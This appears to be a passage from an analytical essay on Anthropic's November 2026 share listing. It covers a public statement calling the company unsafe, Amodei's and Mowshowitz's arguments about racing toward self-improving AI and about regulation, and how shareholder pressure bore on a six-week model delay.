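On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signatories argued that Anthropic warned the world about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause on its own. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, as well as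 people who want AI to advance faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

The signatories have a point about the tension, since eight days earlier Anthropic had told investors it expected its models to double the pace of AI progress. Amodei's distinction between mundane uses of AI in research and full self-improvement is reasonable, but each company currently decides for itself where to draw the line.

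Amodei gave Anthropic's answer in a November essay. He considered stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because the benefits are so great. If Anthropic ever concluded that AI could not be built safely, he wrote, "we would stop". The promise depends on the company's own opinion, and nobody outside can tell when its condition has been met.

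In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that careful work makes AI safer but thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a race to the top moves other companies towards a standard that is still too low, while Anthropic's progress pushes them to move faster. He also notes that Amodei admits a race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. That weakens the case for staying in the lead, though Amodei maintains that a leader has more influence.

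In the essay, Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz supported this part of the essay. It also counts against the charge of regulatory capture, because a company that mainly wanted rules to suit itself would probably have asked for the opposite.

Anthropic now answers to public shareholders. It sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November, in the largest initial public offering on record, whereas Altman had given safety work as a reason to keep OpenAI private in 2026. Investors who pay that much expect growth, and delaying a model can delay revenue. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can legally weigh its stated purpose against shareholders' returns. But shareholders can still sell, and a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and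 keep staff who are paid partly in stock.

The six-week delay was an early test of that pressure. Amodei announced it less than two weeks after the listing, when the shares had fallen below the offer price at least once. By 4 December they were about 45 percent above the offer price, according to *Fortune*. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.
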